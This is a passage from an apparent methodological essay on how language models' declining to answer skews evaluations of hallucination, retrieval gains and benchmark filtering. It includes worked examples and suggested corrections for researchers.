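Reasoning could raise or lower the decline rate. Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra reasoning training made models less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Reasoning might also let a model answer correctly when it would otherwise have been right to decline. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes a Google Research and Technion study that found GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly.

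However, more reasoning doesn't always have much effect. Fable 5.2 was tested on AA-Omniscience at three effort levels, with only the effort setting changed. From high to maximum effort, its accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, and the share of questions it declined or answered only partly stayed at 9% or 10%. This covers only one model at the top of its effort range, and results with no reasoning might differ more. The Arctic models' decline rates differed by 63 points even though all of them used high effort, so the reasoning setting alone can't account for those rates.

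Most comparisons between models can't separate these causes, because two models usually differ in developer, size, training data, later training and release date. The most informative pairs share a base model and differ in one stage of training, like the versions of Olmo-3-7B that Ling and colleagues compared. Outside evaluators can't make such comparisons for commercial models, but they can measure each model's decline rate on their own questions, and should repeat the measurement after every new release.

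### Leaving out models that decline

Researchers may replace or leave out a model that declines too often to give useful results, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo in R2PE. This is practical, but the study then covers only models that answer readily, and readers may assume its findings apply to chat models in general.

In the *HalluLens* figures, the average error rate for all 13 models is 60% on the questions they answered. Leaving out the five models that declined more than half the questions would raise it to 70%, because those five averaged only 44%. Average accuracy would rise only from 24% to 26%, so a researcher looking only at accuracy would have little sign that the sample had changed.

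Researchers who study hallucination, confidence or faulty reasoning need answers to examine, so they are also especially tempted to leave out models that decline to answer. But declining is part of how a model handles uncertainty, which is tied to what they are studying. Excluding these models therefore removes the ones that handle uncertainty differently from the rest.

Researchers can fix this by keeping the model in the study, reporting how many questions it got right, got wrong and declined, and running a second pass that requires an answer to the declined ones. The second pass gives them answers and reasoning to examine, but they should analyse these separately, since a model may reason differently when it has to guess. If they still have to drop the model, they should name it, give its decline rate and limit their conclusions to the models that remained. A replacement model needs its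 own column in every table, which GPT-4 lacked in R2PE, so that readers don't mistake a change of model for a difference between datasets.

### Measuring the gain from retrieval

Researchers often subtract a model's closed-book accuracy from its accuracy with passages and treat the difference as the benefit of retrieval. If the model declined many of the closed-book questions, some of that difference comes from its attempting more questions when given passages.

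Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right with passages. Without them, it gets 300 right and 300 wrong, and declines to answer the other 400. The gain from passages appears to be 40 percentage points. The evaluator then asks the 400 declined questions again, still without passages, and the model gets 100 right. Its closed-book score is now 400 out of 1,000, and the gain is 30 percentage points.

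A quarter of the apparent gain came from questions that the model could already answer. Before the second pass, the real gain could have been anywhere from zero, if the model knew the answers to all the questions it declined, to 40 points, if it knew none of them. This range assumes that the model declined no questions when it had the passages.

If it did decline some questions with passages, those need a second pass too, or the correction will favour the closed-book side. Suppose 50 of the 300 questions that the model failed to get right with passages were declines, and it gets 20 of them right when pressed. The comparison is then 720 against 400, a gain of 32 points. In general:

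gain = (right with passages + right when pressed with passages − right without passages − right when pressed without passages) ÷ all questions

The distortion is worse when researchers compare models. A second model with the same knowledge might guess when it has no passage, and get 400 questions right. With passages it would get 700 right, the same as the cautious model. Its gain would be 30 percentage points and the cautious model's 40, so the cautious model would seem to make better use of the passages.

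*FanOutQA* may have a related error. Zhu and colleagues use the closed-book setting as each model's baseline, and most of their models did worse when they could search Wikipedia, apparently because long passages made them lose track of the question. GPT-4 declined 44% of the closed-book questions, so its baseline was probably too low. This would understate any harm that searching did to its score and overstate any benefit.

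In the *LABEL* study, Rayeed and colleagues took some safety questions and replaced a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts with one from the drug's official label. On the 135 questions whose answer the label stated, accuracy across three small models rose from 40.0% to 55.8%, and the decline rate fell by 12.1 points. Most of the new right answers probably came from reading the label, since it contained the answer. But the models may have already known some of those answers, and the study can't show how many without a second pass.

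Irrelevant passages make some models decline to answer more often, which can lower their accuracy. A researcher might conclude that the passages had confused these models, when in many cases the models had only declined to answer.

For a company deciding whether to add search to a chatbot, the uncorrected 40-point gain is the relevant figure, because its users would have received 400 non-answers without search. The corrected 30-point gain is better for a researcher who wants to know how much information the passages added. A study can report both, along with the decline rate in each setting. With multiple-choice questions, it should also allow for lucky guesses, which would otherwise make the corrected gain too small.

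### Filtering out what a model knows

Some researchers ask questions closed-book to decide which ones to use in a later experiment. To test how a model uses a passage, they may first remove the questions it can answer from memory. If the model falsely abstains on a question, that question stays in the set even though the model knows the answer.

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, studied whether models can judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They made insufficient passages by removing the supporting paragraphs. A model that could answer without those paragraphs might call such a passage sufficient, so they first asked GPT-4o the questions without any context. A second model graded each answer as correct, incorrect or unclear, and they removed only the questions whose answers were graded correct.

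Removing the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without a passage cut HotpotQA from 7,405 questions to 2,291 and 2WikiMultihop from 12,576 to 5,672. A reply such as "I do not have enough information" isn't a correct answer, so any question that got one would have stayed in the set, along with those that GPT-4o got wrong.

Jain and Garimella don't say how often GPT-4o declined, so the size of the problem is unknown. Even a low rate could matter, because declined questions make up a larger share of the much smaller set left after filtering. In *HalluLens*, GPT-4o declined 4.1% of the questions. At that rate, it would have declined about 300 of HotpotQA's 7,405 questions, or 13% of the 2,291 that remained after filtering. Only the declined questions that GPT-4o could have answered if pressed would be a problem. GPT-4o also did some of the judging in the main experiment, where it could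 have used any facts it remembered.

GPT-4o's decline rate could also have been much higher than 4.1% with a different prompt. In Wen, Howe and Wang's test on SQuAD2, where the prompt referred to missing documents, the rate was 40%. The wording of the filter's prompt can therefore determine which questions end up in the benchmark.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. One sample question from 2WikiMultihop is "Which film came out first, Kauravar or Beyond The Sunset?" A model guessing with no information about either film has a 50% chance of being right, so a filter that tests each question once will wrongly remove about half of such questions.

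Researchers could filter better by prompting the model for a best guess, repeating each question several times, and removing those it answers correctly more consistently than chance would explain. They should list separately the questions it still declines to answer, so that they can run the main analysis with and without them. They should also check the filter against every model in the experiment, since what GPT-4o can answer from memory is a poor guide to what another model can. To give all the models the same questions, they can remove any question that at least one model can answer from memory. Filtering separately for each model would leave different sets, and the model that declines most often would keep the most questions that it could already answer from memory.
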